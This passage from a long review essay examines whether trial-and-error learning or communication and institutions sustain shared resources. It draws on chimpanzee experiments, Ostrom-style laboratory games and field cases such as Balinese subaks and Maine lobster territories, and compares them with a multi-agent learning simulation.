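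With separate chutes, the carrots kept coming for 4 minutes 49 seconds on average before a chimpanzee pulled the rod. With a shared chute, they lasted 1 minute 44 seconds, long enough for only about 11 of the 40 deliveries. Over eight trials in each condition, the chimpanzees learned to wait longer when they had their own supply but pulled the rod sooner when they shared one.

This is the most direct test in any of these animals of whether learning leads to restraint in a commons, and its result counts against the idea. The same chimpanzees were able to wait, since they learned to do so when it benefited only themselves. But when the food is shared, a chimpanzee that waits and loses the bait has reason to grab sooner next time, which gives its partner reason to grab even sooner. Eight trials are very few, though, and the agents in the commons game needed hundreds of episodes to recover.

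Pairs with low tolerance (those that did not readily share food in an earlier test) kept the shared supply of carrots going for longer. The lower-ranking chimpanzee in these pairs also seemed less likely to pull the rod, although this result was not quite statistically significant. If only the dominant partner dares to touch the rod, it can wait without the risk that the other will pull first. Fear of the dominant animal would then limit competition, much as a territory does.

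### Four chimpanzees and a lid

A later study at Leipzig Zoo tested chimpanzees in groups rather than pairs. In *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026) gave 15 chimpanzees a tub of yoghurt that they could eat only by dipping sticks into it. The sticks also held up the lid. There was one stick for each animal, and if the chimpanzees removed them all, the lid closed within 10 seconds and stayed shut. At least one chimpanzee therefore had to go without a stick so that the others could keep eating. In a control condition there was no lid, so the chimpanzees had no reason to leave a stick in place.

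| Group | Last stick removed, with lid | Last stick removed, no lid |
|---|---|---|
| Two chimpanzees | 56 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Four chimpanzees | 165 seconds | 82 seconds |

Groups of four left the last stick in place about 83 seconds longer when removing it would end the meal, with a 95% interval of 43 to 132 seconds. For pairs, the difference was about 12 seconds, which could be due to chance. This surprised the researchers, who had registered in advance a prediction that groups of four would do worse than pairs.

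The lid added much more time in the larger groups, even after using the control condition to account for the extra time that more animals might take to remove more sticks regardless of the lid. Groups of four may also have lasted longer because they are more likely to include a chimpanzee content to go without. Sutherland and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because pairs that included such individuals did not last as long as the best groups of four.

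The result is impressive because a chimpanzee that held back got no obvious reward. The chimpanzees did not take turns or share sticks, so one that left the last stick alone mostly watched the others eat. But the yoghurt did not grow back, so the study tested whether they could keep access open, not whether they could let a stock recover. The comparison also differs from the one in the carrot study, where Koomen and Herrmann compared sharing with having a separate supply and found that sharing shortened the time to collapse. Sutherland and colleagues compared a dilemma with no dilemma, so their figures show that the groups held back somewhat, but not that they did as well as they could have.

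The results also don't show that the groups learned restraint by trial and error. The chimpanzees had already passed a test of whether they understood the apparatus. Sutherland and colleagues discuss a proposal by Brooks and Yamamoto that chimpanzees are more competitive in pairs, and that their cooperation evolved to deal with group problems such as defending a territory. If that is right, the difference between pairs and groups of four may be due more to natural selection than to anything the chimpanzees learned during the experiment.

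### Does tolerance help?

Low tolerance helped in the carrot study, but in the yoghurt study the most tolerant groups of four kept the last stick in place about 67 seconds longer than the least tolerant groups. The apparent contradiction is less direct than it first seems.

Koomen and Herrmann measured tolerance by how two chimpanzees behaved around shared food, so their scores partly reflect whether one animal could dominate the other. Sutherland and colleagues measured it by how often chimpanzees spent time within arm's reach of each other. These are different things, since two chimpanzees that often sit together might still compete over food.

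The results also differ between pairs and groups of four. Among Sutherland and colleagues' pairs, tolerance had no clear effect, though the estimate leaned slightly in the same direction as in 2018. A dominant chimpanzee can intimidate one partner but would struggle to watch three at once, so a larger group may depend more on members holding back voluntarily. This would also explain why tolerance mattered most in groups of four whose members were close in rank, where it added about 97 seconds. It had almost no effect in the groups with the largest differences in rank.

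The evidence that tolerance helps is weaker than the publicity suggests. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups* (2026) says that social tolerance and restraint by high-ranking animals "drive success". The 95% interval for the overall effect of tolerance on how long the yoghurt stayed open runs from about 6 seconds shorter to 137 seconds longer, and the study had only seven groups of four, drawn from the same 15 animals. The yoghurt stayed open about 80 seconds longer when the dominant chimpanzee had the smallest share of stick time than when it had the largest. The interval for this difference also includes zero, and the researchers ran that analysis only after seeing the earlier results.

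The researchers had expected the opposite in groups with large differences in rank, where they thought a dominant animal would keep the yoghurt open by monopolising it. It is unclear why a dominant chimpanzee would go without. It may be more generous, less hungry, or confident that it can get a stick later. Generosity would mean that the groups succeeded because of concern for others, whereas an animal confident of getting a stick later would lose little by waiting.

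### Children, and chimpanzees in the wild

Koomen and Herrmann had earlier given pairs of six-year-old German children a task similar to the juice cylinder. Sutherland and colleagues report that 40% of the pairs sustained the supply. The most successful pairs talked, made rules and got fairly equal shares, whereas the chimpanzees did best when one of them drank most of the juice. The children also improved over three shared trials, while the chimpanzees with the carrots got worse over eight.

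That difference in learning fits the institutional view better than the view that trial and error is enough. After a collapse, a child can say what went wrong and propose taking smaller amounts, so both partners can change at once. A chimpanzee that changes alone may just leave more for its partner. The chimpanzees gestured towards each other 10 times in the shared juice sessions and once when each had its own cylinder, but the gestures were not necessary for success. The comparison can't show how much of the children's advantage came from talking, because children also differ from chimpanzees in many other ways, including a stronger preference for fairness.

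Dominance has limits outside the laboratory too. Koomen and Herrmann cite the Ngogo chimpanzees, a wild community in Uganda that hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys nearly disappeared from the area. An owl limpet can patrol its patch of rock and push out intruders it meets, but a chimpanzee probably can't keep the rest of a large community away from monkeys moving through the treetops, so any monkey it spares is left for another chimpanzee to catch. Monkeys also breed slowly, which gives a hunter little chance to learn that sparing them now would leave more to catch later.

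## What talking and sanctions add in experiments with people

Unlike comparisons of children with chimpanzees, experiments with adults can show how much talking helps, because researchers can give similar groups the same resource and let members of only some groups talk to or punish each other.

### Eight people and a shared investment

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, fine each other, do both or do neither. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the game and its results. Each round, eight people divided their tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group put in more. This is an appropriation game because adding a token to the shared investment is like sending another boat to a fishing ground. However, the game has no stock,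 and every round starts afresh.

If the group puts *X* tokens into the shared investment, its surplus over what those tokens would have earned privately is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*). The surplus is largest at 36 tokens. At the Nash equilibrium each person puts in 8, or 64 in total, and the surplus is about 39% of the maximum. If everyone puts in 9, the total is 72 and the surplus is zero.

People with 25 tokens each who could neither talk nor fine anyone got only 21% of the maximum, which is worse than the equilibrium.

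| What the group could do (25 tokens each) | Share of maximum surplus | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine each other | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Standard game theory predicts that talking would change nothing in these experiments, because choices were anonymous and nobody enforced the agreements. If a group agreed to put in 4.5 tokens each, for the best total of 36, someone who secretly put in about 20 would get 2.5 times as much of the surplus as they would by keeping the agreement. People who talked once broke their agreements 25% of the time, compared with 13% for people who talked before every round.

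The temptation to cheat is smaller when people have less to invest. With 10 tokens each, a cheat can get at most about 1.9 times a fair share. Groups with 10 tokens each got 34% of the maximum without talking and 99% when they talked before every round. Ostrom compares people with fewer tokens to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws, and people with more tokens to farmers using chainsaws.

Groups that could fine but not talk did worse than groups without fines. People paid to fine each other far more than theory predicts, mostly targeting those who had put the most into the shared investment, and the fines cost more than they gained. The agents in the 2017 commons game also used their beams more than was good for the group. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom adds that a few people who had taken little were fined, apparently in revenge by people who had been fined themselves.

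The 90% result is the best in the table, but it comes from groups that voted for fines. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the figure probably overstates what the same fines would do for an average group.

Villagers who use shared resources have behaved broadly like university students in these experiments. Ostrom's lecture describes experiments by Juan Camilo Cárdenas in Colombian schoolhouses, in which more than 200 people who used local forests decided how much to harvest. In a related study, people from five villages could talk, while people from five others faced an official harvest limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the official limit took more than those who could talk.

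### A resource that grows back

The investment game leaves out regrowth, movement and timing, all of which mattered in the commons game. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) included all three. Five people moved around a grid of 29 by 29 squares on their screens, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens appeared faster where more tokens remained. Each period began with 210 tokens and lasted four minutes. A group that kept the grid about half full and cleared it just before the end could expect to collect about 665 tokens.

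This is probably the closest human counterpart to the DeepMind simulation. The important difference is that people could not remove a rival from the grid, but could pay one token to take two from somebody else. Hughes and colleagues gave self-interested agents the ability to impose fines, and those agents also failed to sustain their harvest.

The researchers ran 33 groups for six periods each. Half of the treatments began with three silent periods without fines and then allowed text chat before each period, fines during it, or both. The others used the reverse order. Groups that started in silence cleared the grid in about 90 seconds, then looked at an empty screen until the period ended. They cleared it even faster in the second and third periods.

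In the study's regression, a group without talk or fines was estimated to collect about 289 tokens in its first period and 269 in its third, compared with about 407 and 442 for a group that could chat. Since the grid started with 210 tokens, the chatting group harvested nearly four times as much new growth in the third period. Many groups agreed to leave the grid alone for a set time so that it could fill up.

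Fines alone again failed to increase the harvest. The researchers suggest that a person who loses two tokens can't tell whether the complaint is about speed, location or the amount taken. People who had been fined slowed down if their group could talk, but if it couldn't, they behaved no differently from anyone else. The beam in the commons game didn't depend on the rival learning why it was hit, because removing the rival stopped it from harvesting.

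Groups that had only talked kept most of their gains after the experimenters ended the chat, but groups that had both talked and used fines did not. The researchers think that fining eroded the groups' agreements. However, they did not assign groups to use fines, so groups whose agreements were already failing may have fined more.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar result from another experiment in which returns were not proportional to effort. Punishment did not increase cooperation or yields, whether or not participants could talk, and talking was significantly more effective than punishment.

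### Territories in the laboratory

Silent groups did much better when each person had a territory. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) had 33 groups of five harvest a similar grid for three rounds without talking. In the first round, anyone could harvest anywhere. The tokens ran out after 82 seconds on average, and each person collected about 180, a third of what careful harvesting would have brought.

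In the second round, each member of some groups got a fifth of the grid as a private plot. Anyone could still enter a neighbour's plot, but the computer detected 10% of thefts. The penalty was 5 tokens for the first detected theft, 10 for the second and 15 for each one after that.

| Second round | Tokens per person | Time until the last token was collected |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone, after a vote against plots | 178 | 86 seconds |
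| Plots chosen by vote | 278 | 290 seconds |
| Plots imposed | 289 | 319 seconds |

The plots worked equally well whether or not groups chose them. People stole only about 16 tokens each, even though the first thefts were profitable on average, since each stolen token was worth 1 and carried a 10% chance of a 5-token penalty. Few people managed their plots perfectly, which would have earned them about 660 tokens each in a full round.

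The experiment supports the main mechanism in the 2017 paper. Once people could expect to collect what grew back, they left more tokens to grow, without discussing it. But the researchers drew the boundaries and a computer punished trespass, so the people in these groups did not have to keep others out themselves. They also knew how tokens grew back, because the researchers had explained it and made them watch it happen, so planning could account for their restraint as well as learning could.

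In the third round, the resource was open to everyone again. Groups that had voted for plots collected 1,002 tokens in total, up from 892 in the first round. Groups whose plots had been imposed rose from 864 to 935, which could be due to chance. Some people may have learned restraint from owning a plot, but those who had voted against plots harvested the most in the open round, partly at the expense of the people who held back.

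In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) let people talk face to face about a resource that stayed open throughout. (A TURF is a territorial use right in a fishery.) Some groups agreed to divide the space into territories among their members, and they slowed their harvesting. People who had taken part in the earlier experiment with private plots made effective rules sooner, though they largely copied the plots they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well but invented a wider variety of rules. Experience gave people an idea for a rule, but they still had to talk to agree on it.

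### Players who do not know the game

Participants who can't talk to each other can still plan, and in most of these experiments they knew how their earnings were determined. Researchers have to withhold that information to come closer to testing pure trial and error.

*Does Information Matter?* (Apesteguia, 2001) compared groups with and without full payoff information in an appropriation game. Twelve groups of six people divided tokens between a shared and a private investment for 50 periods, without talking. Half the groups had tables showing the payoff from every choice. The others knew only that the return on the shared investment depended on what everyone did, and that chance played no part. The published version, *Does information matter in the commons?* (2006), points out that people who use real common-pool resources typically lack precise information about payoffs.

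| | Tokens per person in the shared investment |
|---|---|
| Best for the group | 15.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 20 |
| Average with payoff tables | 19.3 |
| Average without payoff tables | 18.6 |

The two averages did not differ significantly. People who had to learn from results did about as badly as people who could have calculated the answer. Both groups were much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the best outcome, which would have paid nearly twice as much. The uninformed groups did have some information, since they saw the group's total and their own average and marginal returns after each period. But investment also looked similar in one further group that saw only the total and its own earnings.

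Practice made the overuse slightly worse. Between the first and last thirds of the experiment, average investment rose from 18.7 to 19.5 with the tables and from 18.2 to 19.0 without them.

Apesteguia also considers a rule of thumb that many people reported using in the eight-person game: put more into whichever investment currently has the higher average return. In that game, the rule leads towards a total of 72 tokens and no surplus. It would do much better in Apesteguia's game, where the private return also varies, leading to 15 tokens each and earnings within 1% of the best possible. But the people in Apesteguia's experiment invested considerably more than they would have under the rule.

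### Learning not to give

The most detailed evidence on how people learn from payoffs comes from public goods games. Players in these games contribute to a shared good rather than take from a shared resource, so the evidence applies less directly to fisheries.

In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) studied 236 people in groups of four that changed every period. Each person had 40 coins per period and could put any number into a common pot. In one version, the pot multiplied the coins by 1.6 and divided them equally, so a contributor got back 0.4 for each coin. In the other, it multiplied them by 6.4, so a contributor got back 1.6 for each coin and earned the most by giving everything. People in the "black box" condition entered a number and saw how many coins came out, but were not told any of this or that other people were involved.

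Their behaviour resembled several of the learning rules from theory. After a fall in earnings, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to change their contribution, and they made larger and more varied changes. They tended to go back after a change that lowered their earnings and to continue in the same direction after one that raised them. People who knew all the rules showed the same patterns, so this knowledge did not stop them from learning by trial and error. An earlier version, *Learning in a Black Box* (2013), reports that both groups approached the Nash equilibrium at about the same rate.

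The rule of continuing in a direction that increases profit and reversing after a loss led simulated firms to collude, because they came to move together. Nax and colleagues reshuffled their groups every period, which makes it hard for members to move together, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether lasting groups could arrive at restraint by trial and error in the same way.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, asked how easily people can detect the effect of their own contribution. If a contributor gets back *m* for each unit given in a group of *N*, then the contributor's influence is

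|1 − *m*| / (|1 − *m*| + *m*(*N* − 1)).

The numerator is how much a person's own choice can change their earnings, and the last term is how much everyone else's choices can change them. The researchers tested the measure over 16 rounds with people who thought they were putting money into a box.

| Group size | Return to the giver per unit | Influence over own earnings | Giving by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
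| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Just over 50% |

In the first row, giving began at 46%, so people learned fairly quickly that it cost them money. In the other two rows, people seem to have learned nothing on average. The same calculation for the orchard with twelve users gives 0.75/(0.75 + 2.75), or about 21%. A user would struggle to tell from experience what picking an apple does, and with a clearer signal, they would learn only that picking benefits them.

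Burton-Chellew and West also gathered 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. Giving started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, faster where people had more influence over their own earnings. They conclude that people mostly start out confused and learn to benefit themselves. Other researchers think giving falls because people start out generous and stop when others take advantage of them. Estimates of how many participants are confused range from about half in early studies to 4–10% in some recent ones.

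In the eight-person commons game, learning helped a little. Groups with 25 tokens each started well below the equilibrium earnings and improved towards them. In public goods games, contributions usually start above the equilibrium and decline towards it. Learning from payoffs thus seems to bring people close to the Nash equilibrium from either side. In a commons, it can correct the worst overuse but usually won't lead to the best outcome for the group.

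### What talk contributes

Talk can spread information about the best plan, but knowing that plan is evidently not enough if a person can't expect the others to follow it. People in the eight-person game usually began by working out which total would earn the group the most. In an experiment by Robert Moir that Ostrom describes, the researcher told the players of a commons game the best joint strategy. Harvesting changed in the next round and then went back to what it had been. Isaac, McCue and Plott gave the same kind of information to players of a public goods game and got no improvement.

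Information about other people can even do harm. *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (2013) reports that groups used up a shared pool of tokens faster in the first round when members could see more of what others were doing. It notes that most people cooperate only if others do, so someone who sees a neighbour grab tokens has a reason to grab some too.

Promises are a more likely explanation for why talking helps. In the eight-person game, a single conversation raised the surplus from 21% to 55%, and everyone knew that the others had agreed to a particular number. When most people kept to it, the rest had reason to trust them next time. Further conversations raised the surplus to 73% and gave people a chance to complain about cheating. They could tell from the total that somebody had cheated, but not who, and they scolded the whole group.

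These comparisons don't fully separate the effects of a promise, a plan and a feeling of belonging to a group, since a single conversation can produce all three. In a blog post about the 2010 experiment, published in *Science*, Janssen wrote that the team was not sure exactly why talk had such a strong and lasting effect. The lasting effect suggests that people needed talk more to establish restraint than to maintain it, at least for the 12 minutes of harvesting that followed.

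Some agreements would also be very hard to discover by individual trial and error. Everyone can earn more if all five people collect nothing from the grid for 30 seconds, but a person who waits while the other four keep collecting earns less and learns not to wait. As with the rotation in Alanya, the group has to try the change together.

### Are the sessions too short?

A defender of trial and error can object that these experiments leave people very little time to learn. The agents in the 2017 commons game began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. The groups in the 2010 experiment played six periods of four minutes each, and 1,500 such periods would take a person 100 hours.

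The usual reply is that silent groups show no sign of improving with practice. They emptied the grid faster the second and third time, and Apesteguia's groups overused their resource slightly more after 50 periods than at the start. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues also brought some people back to the laboratory for another experiment with the same first round, and those people behaved much as they had before.

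This reply is weaker than it looks, because the 2017 agents also got worse for hundreds of episodes before they improved. The human sellers in the long experiment by Friedman and colleagues did the same, and a session of ordinary length would have ended before they improved. But those markets had only two or three sellers, who could watch one another. Larger groups whose members see less of what others do may take much longer to recover, or may never recover.

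In a fishery where the effect of fishing on the stock shows up once a year, even 50 rounds would take 50 years. The groups that could chat, by contrast, collected far more in the first four minutes after they were allowed to.

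## Human communities that sustain resources without planning to

A village may have centuries to learn how to share a resource, far longer than the few hours people have in a laboratory. In that time its members could come to use the resource sustainably without anyone having worked out how. They may be too few to damage it, copy neighbours whose harvests are good, or follow old rules without knowing why the rules help. If any of these explains a real success, negotiation isn't the only way to sustain a resource, but that wouldn't show that individual trial and error is enough.

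### Sparing a resource by accident

Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, propose a test for telling conservation from luck. A practice has to prevent or reduce damage to a species or habitat, and it has to exist for that purpose. A practice also meets the second condition if it spread because the people who followed it survived or prospered, even if their conscious aim is to please spirits.

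In many apparent successes, there was no common-pool dilemma to solve. Some writers claimed that the !Kung of southern Africa limited their hunting to protect their game. The !Kung took less than 1% of the local large herbivores by weight, when they could have taken 10–20% sustainably, so their hunting posed no dilemma. They more likely hunted so little because their weapons brought in too little meat per hour to make more hunting worthwhile.

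Even restraint that requires sacrifice can have a purpose other than conservation. For the summer bison hunt, the Cheyenne appointed camp police who beat anyone who started early and scattered the herd. The rule against starting early made individuals hold back, but it probably helped the tribe kill more bison.

A hunter may also leave an area before the game is gone simply because hunting is better elsewhere. According to biologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, a forager gets the most food per hour by leaving a patch once staying would bring in less than moving on. Suppose a patch holds 16 kg of game, and a hunter would take 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 kg in successive hours. If moving on brings 3.5 kg an hour on average, including travel, the hunter should leave after two hours, with 6 kg still there.

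The hunter can learn this by trial and error, which only requires noticing falling returns and remembering what other places yield. Smith and Wishnie describe a simulation in which hunters who cared only about efficient foraging often harvested sustainably. But this restraint disappears when the resource is under pressure. If game becomes scarce everywhere and moving on brings only 1.5 kg an hour, the same hunter stays for four hours and leaves 1 kg. Herders in a regional drought have no better pasture to move to, so they are more likely to overgraze the one they have.

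It can be hard to tell whether a community is managing a resource or only harvesting it efficiently. Waswanipi Cree hunters in Canada rotated their hunting areas, and Smith suggested that they did so for efficiency. The anthropologist Harvey Feit replied with more detailed evidence that they were managing moose and beaver. Feit's account is plausible if the hunters could keep others out.

### Bows and shotguns

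Giving hunters better weapons should show whether they had been holding back or had been unable to kill more. *Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the Neotropics* (Alvard, 1995) compared two villages in the forests of south-eastern Peru. The Piro of Diamante hunted mainly with shotguns and the Machiguenga of Yomiwato with bows. Shotgun hunts brought in about 1.4 kg of game an hour and bow hunts about 0.3 kg.

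| | Diamante (shotguns) | Yomiwato (bows) |
|---|---|---|
| Meat per person per day | 247 g | 244 g |
| Population | 247 | 99 |
| Meat for the whole village per day | 53 kg | 21 kg |

(The figures per person leave out children under about three and a half.)

The Piro could easily have killed more per person but didn't. Alvard doesn't think they were protecting the game. Beyond a certain amount, more meat was probably worth less to them than the time it took to get, so they used the shotguns to save time. Large monkeys had still nearly disappeared around Diamante, because there were two and a half times as many people to feed.

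A sharper test is whether hunters shoot the animals they come across in areas that are already depleted. Hunters who wanted the stock to recover would let these animals go rather than take the meat. *Conservation by native peoples* (1994) reports that the Piro did not spare such animals. They spent more time in areas where hunting was better, but conservation and efficient foraging both predict that.

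The Piro hunter is in much the same position as a user of the shared orchard, since another villager may shoot a monkey that the hunter spares. Two villages can't represent all hunters, but restraint also appears rare in the wider record. Smith and Wishnie cite a survey of 122 societies in which only 5% of the ethnographic accounts mentioned restraint in harvesting. They note that exceptions can occur where hunters control access to a territory.

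A stock of game can last for generations among people who have learned only to hunt efficiently. This is, in a sense, sustainable use by trial and error, but it lasts only while the population is small and there is little outside demand for the meat.

### Copying the neighbours in Bali

Balinese rice farmers share water that runs downhill through their terraces, and those upstream can take it first. If everyone plants at once, there may not be enough water, but if neighbours plant at different times, pests always have a nearby field of growing rice to move to.

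Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, start with two farmers who could each harvest one unit of rice. If they plant together, the downstream farmer loses some rice to water shortage. If they plant at different times, both lose some to pests. The loss figures are hypothetical.

| Loss to pests | Loss to water shortage | Harvests if they plant together (upstream, downstream) | Harvests if they plant apart |
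|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.4 each |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 and 0.4 | 0.6 each |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 and 0.4 | 0.8 each |

In the first row, both farmers do better by planting together, and each could learn this from experience. In the last row, planting apart gives the larger total harvest. Lansing and colleagues write that both farmers gain from planting together whenever the pest loss is more than half the water loss. The middle row meets this condition, but planting together there raises the total from 1.2 to 1.4 while reducing the downstream farmer's harvest. That farmer would keep changing planting dates to avoid overlapping with the upstream farmer, who would keep changing dates to match. The upstream farmer could end this by giving up some water in return for fewer pests, but both farmers would have to agree to the exchange.

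The larger model puts 10,000 farms on a square grid. Each farm begins with one of four planting schedules at random, and its harvest is

5 − *a*/(0.1 + *p*) − *b* × *w*,

where *p* is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, *w* is the share of all farms on it, and *a* and *b* set how serious pests and water shortage are. In one of the simulations, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 9.6.

| Situation | Loss to pests | Loss to water shortage | Harvest |
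|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules chosen at random | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Neighbours all agree, each schedule has a quarter of all farms | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Every farm on one schedule | 0.5 | 9.6 | Total failure |

After each crop, every farmer adopts the schedule of whichever of the four nearest neighbours had the best harvest. A few farmers switch at random. Patches of farms with the same schedule soon form, and within ten crops, or about five years, the average harvest is close to its maximum. Copying whatever most neighbours do works about as well, so the farmers don't need to compare harvests. Copying a neighbour at random works less well.

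When users of a shared fishery copy the best earner, they waste everything it could yield. Copying helps in this model because a farmer who matches the neighbours also protects them from pests. The model shows that copying can coordinate farmers whose interests mostly agree. Its grid has no upstream or downstream, so it doesn't test whether farmers at the top of a canal would give up their advantage.

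When pests and water shortage are about equally important, the model produces patches of every size, and each time the size doubles, the number of patches larger than that size roughly halves. Lansing and colleagues found a close match to this pattern in satellite images of six rice-growing regions. The similarity between fields also fades with distance about as slowly as it does in the model.

The match is striking, but it doesn't show how the farmers produce the pattern. The pattern appears only when *b* is about 20 times *a*, and the researchers set those numbers by hand, so the model doesn't explain why real pests and water shortages should balance at that ratio. They also acknowledge that such patterns can arise for many reasons. Farmers who weighed pests against water at a meeting might well produce the same patches as farmers who copied each other.

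### Meetings, temples and lords

Stefan Thurner, one of the researchers, said in an announcement by IIASA (2017), a research institute in Austria, that the system becomes stable "without any planning". That is true of the simulated farmers, but real farmers plan together. They belong to a *subak*, an association of farmers who share a water source, and choose their schedules by consensus at its meetings. If several subaks share water, their elected leaders negotiate at regional water temples, using an elaborate calendar. Subaks can fine members who steal water and, in serious cases, cut off their supply.

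Lansing and colleagues report all of this except the penalties, and say they left out the lengthy discussions to see whether very simple rules would be enough. They regard the meetings as trial and error too, since farmers try a schedule and change it if the harvest suffers. That is reasonable, but this is a group experiment like the one that produced the fishing rotation in Alanya, and it depends on talking.

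The Indonesian government unintentionally tested the value of coordination in the 1970s, when it took scheduling away from the subaks and told farmers to plant new rice varieties as often as possible. Harvests rose at first, but within two years officials were reporting chaos in the water supply and explosions of pests. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, farmers pressed for a return to scheduling by the water temples, and the authorities scolded them for religious conservatism. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to coordinating their planting.

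This is good evidence that coordination mattered, but weaker evidence about where coordination comes from. The farmers had orders to plant continuously, so they weren't free to adjust to their neighbours, and they already knew the old system when they returned to it.

Some specialists on Bali reject more of Lansing's account. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, argues that Lansing read the historical sources selectively and left out the lords' role in managing irrigation. She also doubts that the subak kept the same form for 900 years. If lords directed much of the work, the system needed planning, though by fewer people. Alternatively, lords may have organised dams while farmers settled planting dates among themselves.

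Andrew Vayda also objects that the two main insect pests of Balinese rice were a much smaller threat before the new varieties arrived. If pests used to be mild, the farmers were closer to the last row of the two-farmer table, where planting together isn't worthwhile. Lansing has replied that colonial officers reported mice and rats invading the fields, which shows that there were pests but not how much rice they ate.

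Subaks may not all work the same way. Lansing, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons*, surveyed 20 of them and found several distinct patterns of response to environmental threats. Bali therefore best supports the limited claim that people who already have canals, a few possible schedules and sight of their neighbours' fields can coordinate well without much thought. Keeping the water shared seems to take considerably more thought.

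### Rules that spread because groups do well

Groups can copy rules as well as planting dates. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson developed a theory that groups with better rules last longer, take over other groups or attract imitators, so good rules become more common even if nobody knows why they work. They applied it to shared resources with Brian Paciotti in 2002, and Timothy Waring and others have since extended it to environmental problems in general.

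Suppose two villages, each with 100 fishers, have a closed season. Each fisher earns 10 times the fraction of fishers in their village who keep the rule, minus 1 if they keep it themselves.

| | Share who keep the rule | Earnings of those who keep it | Earnings of those who break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 90% | 8 | 9 |
| Village B | 10% | 0 | 1 |

In both villages, people who break the rule earn more than those who keep it, so fishers who copy the best earner at home will abandon it. But across the two villages, people who keep the rule earn 7.2 on average and people who break it earn 1.8. The rule spreads if village B adopts village A's customs or loses its waters to village A. If half of each village kept the rule, those who kept it would earn 4 and those who broke it 5 in both villages, so there would be no better village to copy. The process therefore needs groups that differ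 from each other and something that keeps the members of each group alike, such as punishment or a habit of copying the majority.

None of this requires foresight, but it requires abilities that the agents in the commons game lacked. Members have to learn a rule that may never visibly benefit them, and recognise when someone breaks it. A village that borrows the rule also has to copy all of it, even the parts that seem pointless. If village B adopts the closed season but not the penalty for fishing in it, the rule will probably fail. People can follow and pass on such rules without understanding the resource, but they probably need language to do so.

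Clear examples are hard to find. The Kayapó of the Brazilian Amazon leave some honey, pollen and brood in a hive for a deity who, they believe, encourages the bees to return. This practice might help sustain the bees for reasons unrelated to the belief, but Smith and Wishnie point out that the Kayapó reach the hive by cutting down the tree, which exposes what remains to predators, so it is unclear whether the bees benefit. Inherited beliefs can also encourage heavier use. Some Northern Algonquian hunters in Canada believed that animals they killed and treated respectfully would be reborn, so they thought killing as many as possible would keep game plentiful.

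Smith and Wishnie think this kind of selection rarely favours conservation, because the benefit comes late and people who don't conserve share in it, but they allow that culture may be better than genes at spreading habits that help a group. Bali's temple rites are a plausible example. Households put a good deal into them, and they help to coordinate planting. Subaks that coordinated would have had better harvests, which their neighbours could see. But no records survive of early groups that failed to coordinate and lost out, so this account is a reconstruction.

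### Lobster territories in Maine

The lobster fishery in Maine has better records. According to *Capturing the Commons*, a newcomer needs both a state licence and admission to the group that fishes from a particular harbour, known as a gang, and may then set traps only in that gang's traditional waters. If someone keeps setting traps outside those waters, people secretly destroy that person's gear. No statute sets these boundaries, but Scheirer (2003), in *Analysis of the Spatial Dynamics of the American Lobster (Homarus Americanus) Fishery*, found that they at least partly shaped where boats fished.

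Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, explain lobster territories through decisions to invade or defend. They identify three stages over the past century and explain each as a Nash equilibrium. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an intruder gains 10 in a season if left alone but loses 5 if the owners cut the intruder's traps. The owners lose 8 if they allow the intrusion and 3 if they defend the boundary, so they will defend it, and the intruder does better to stay away. If the boundary is so far out that they would lose 9 by defending it, they will stop defending it. In the past, territories did lie fairly close to shore, and the sense of ownership was weak further out.

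Monk, Barbier and colleagues (2018), in *How ecology shapes exploitation*, make a similar prediction for people and animals. They expect foragers to hold territories where a resource is hard to find but stays available long enough for the finder to use most of it. They expect foragers to share information instead if fish are hard to find and soon move on.

A fisher could learn where a territory's boundary is by losing traps, much as an owl limpet learns to avoid a place where a larger limpet has pushed it. The territories are therefore the best case in this field for exclusion that people reached without a formal agreement. But they could be an equilibrium whether people arrived there by experience, calculation or talk. The gangs also do more than the agents with beams, which could not tell rivals apart. Members know who belongs, and whoever cuts an intruder's traps takes a risk that benefits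 the whole gang.

A harbour gang that keeps strangers out still needs some limit on what its members take, because they compete with each other. The same is true of an orchard with more than a few users.

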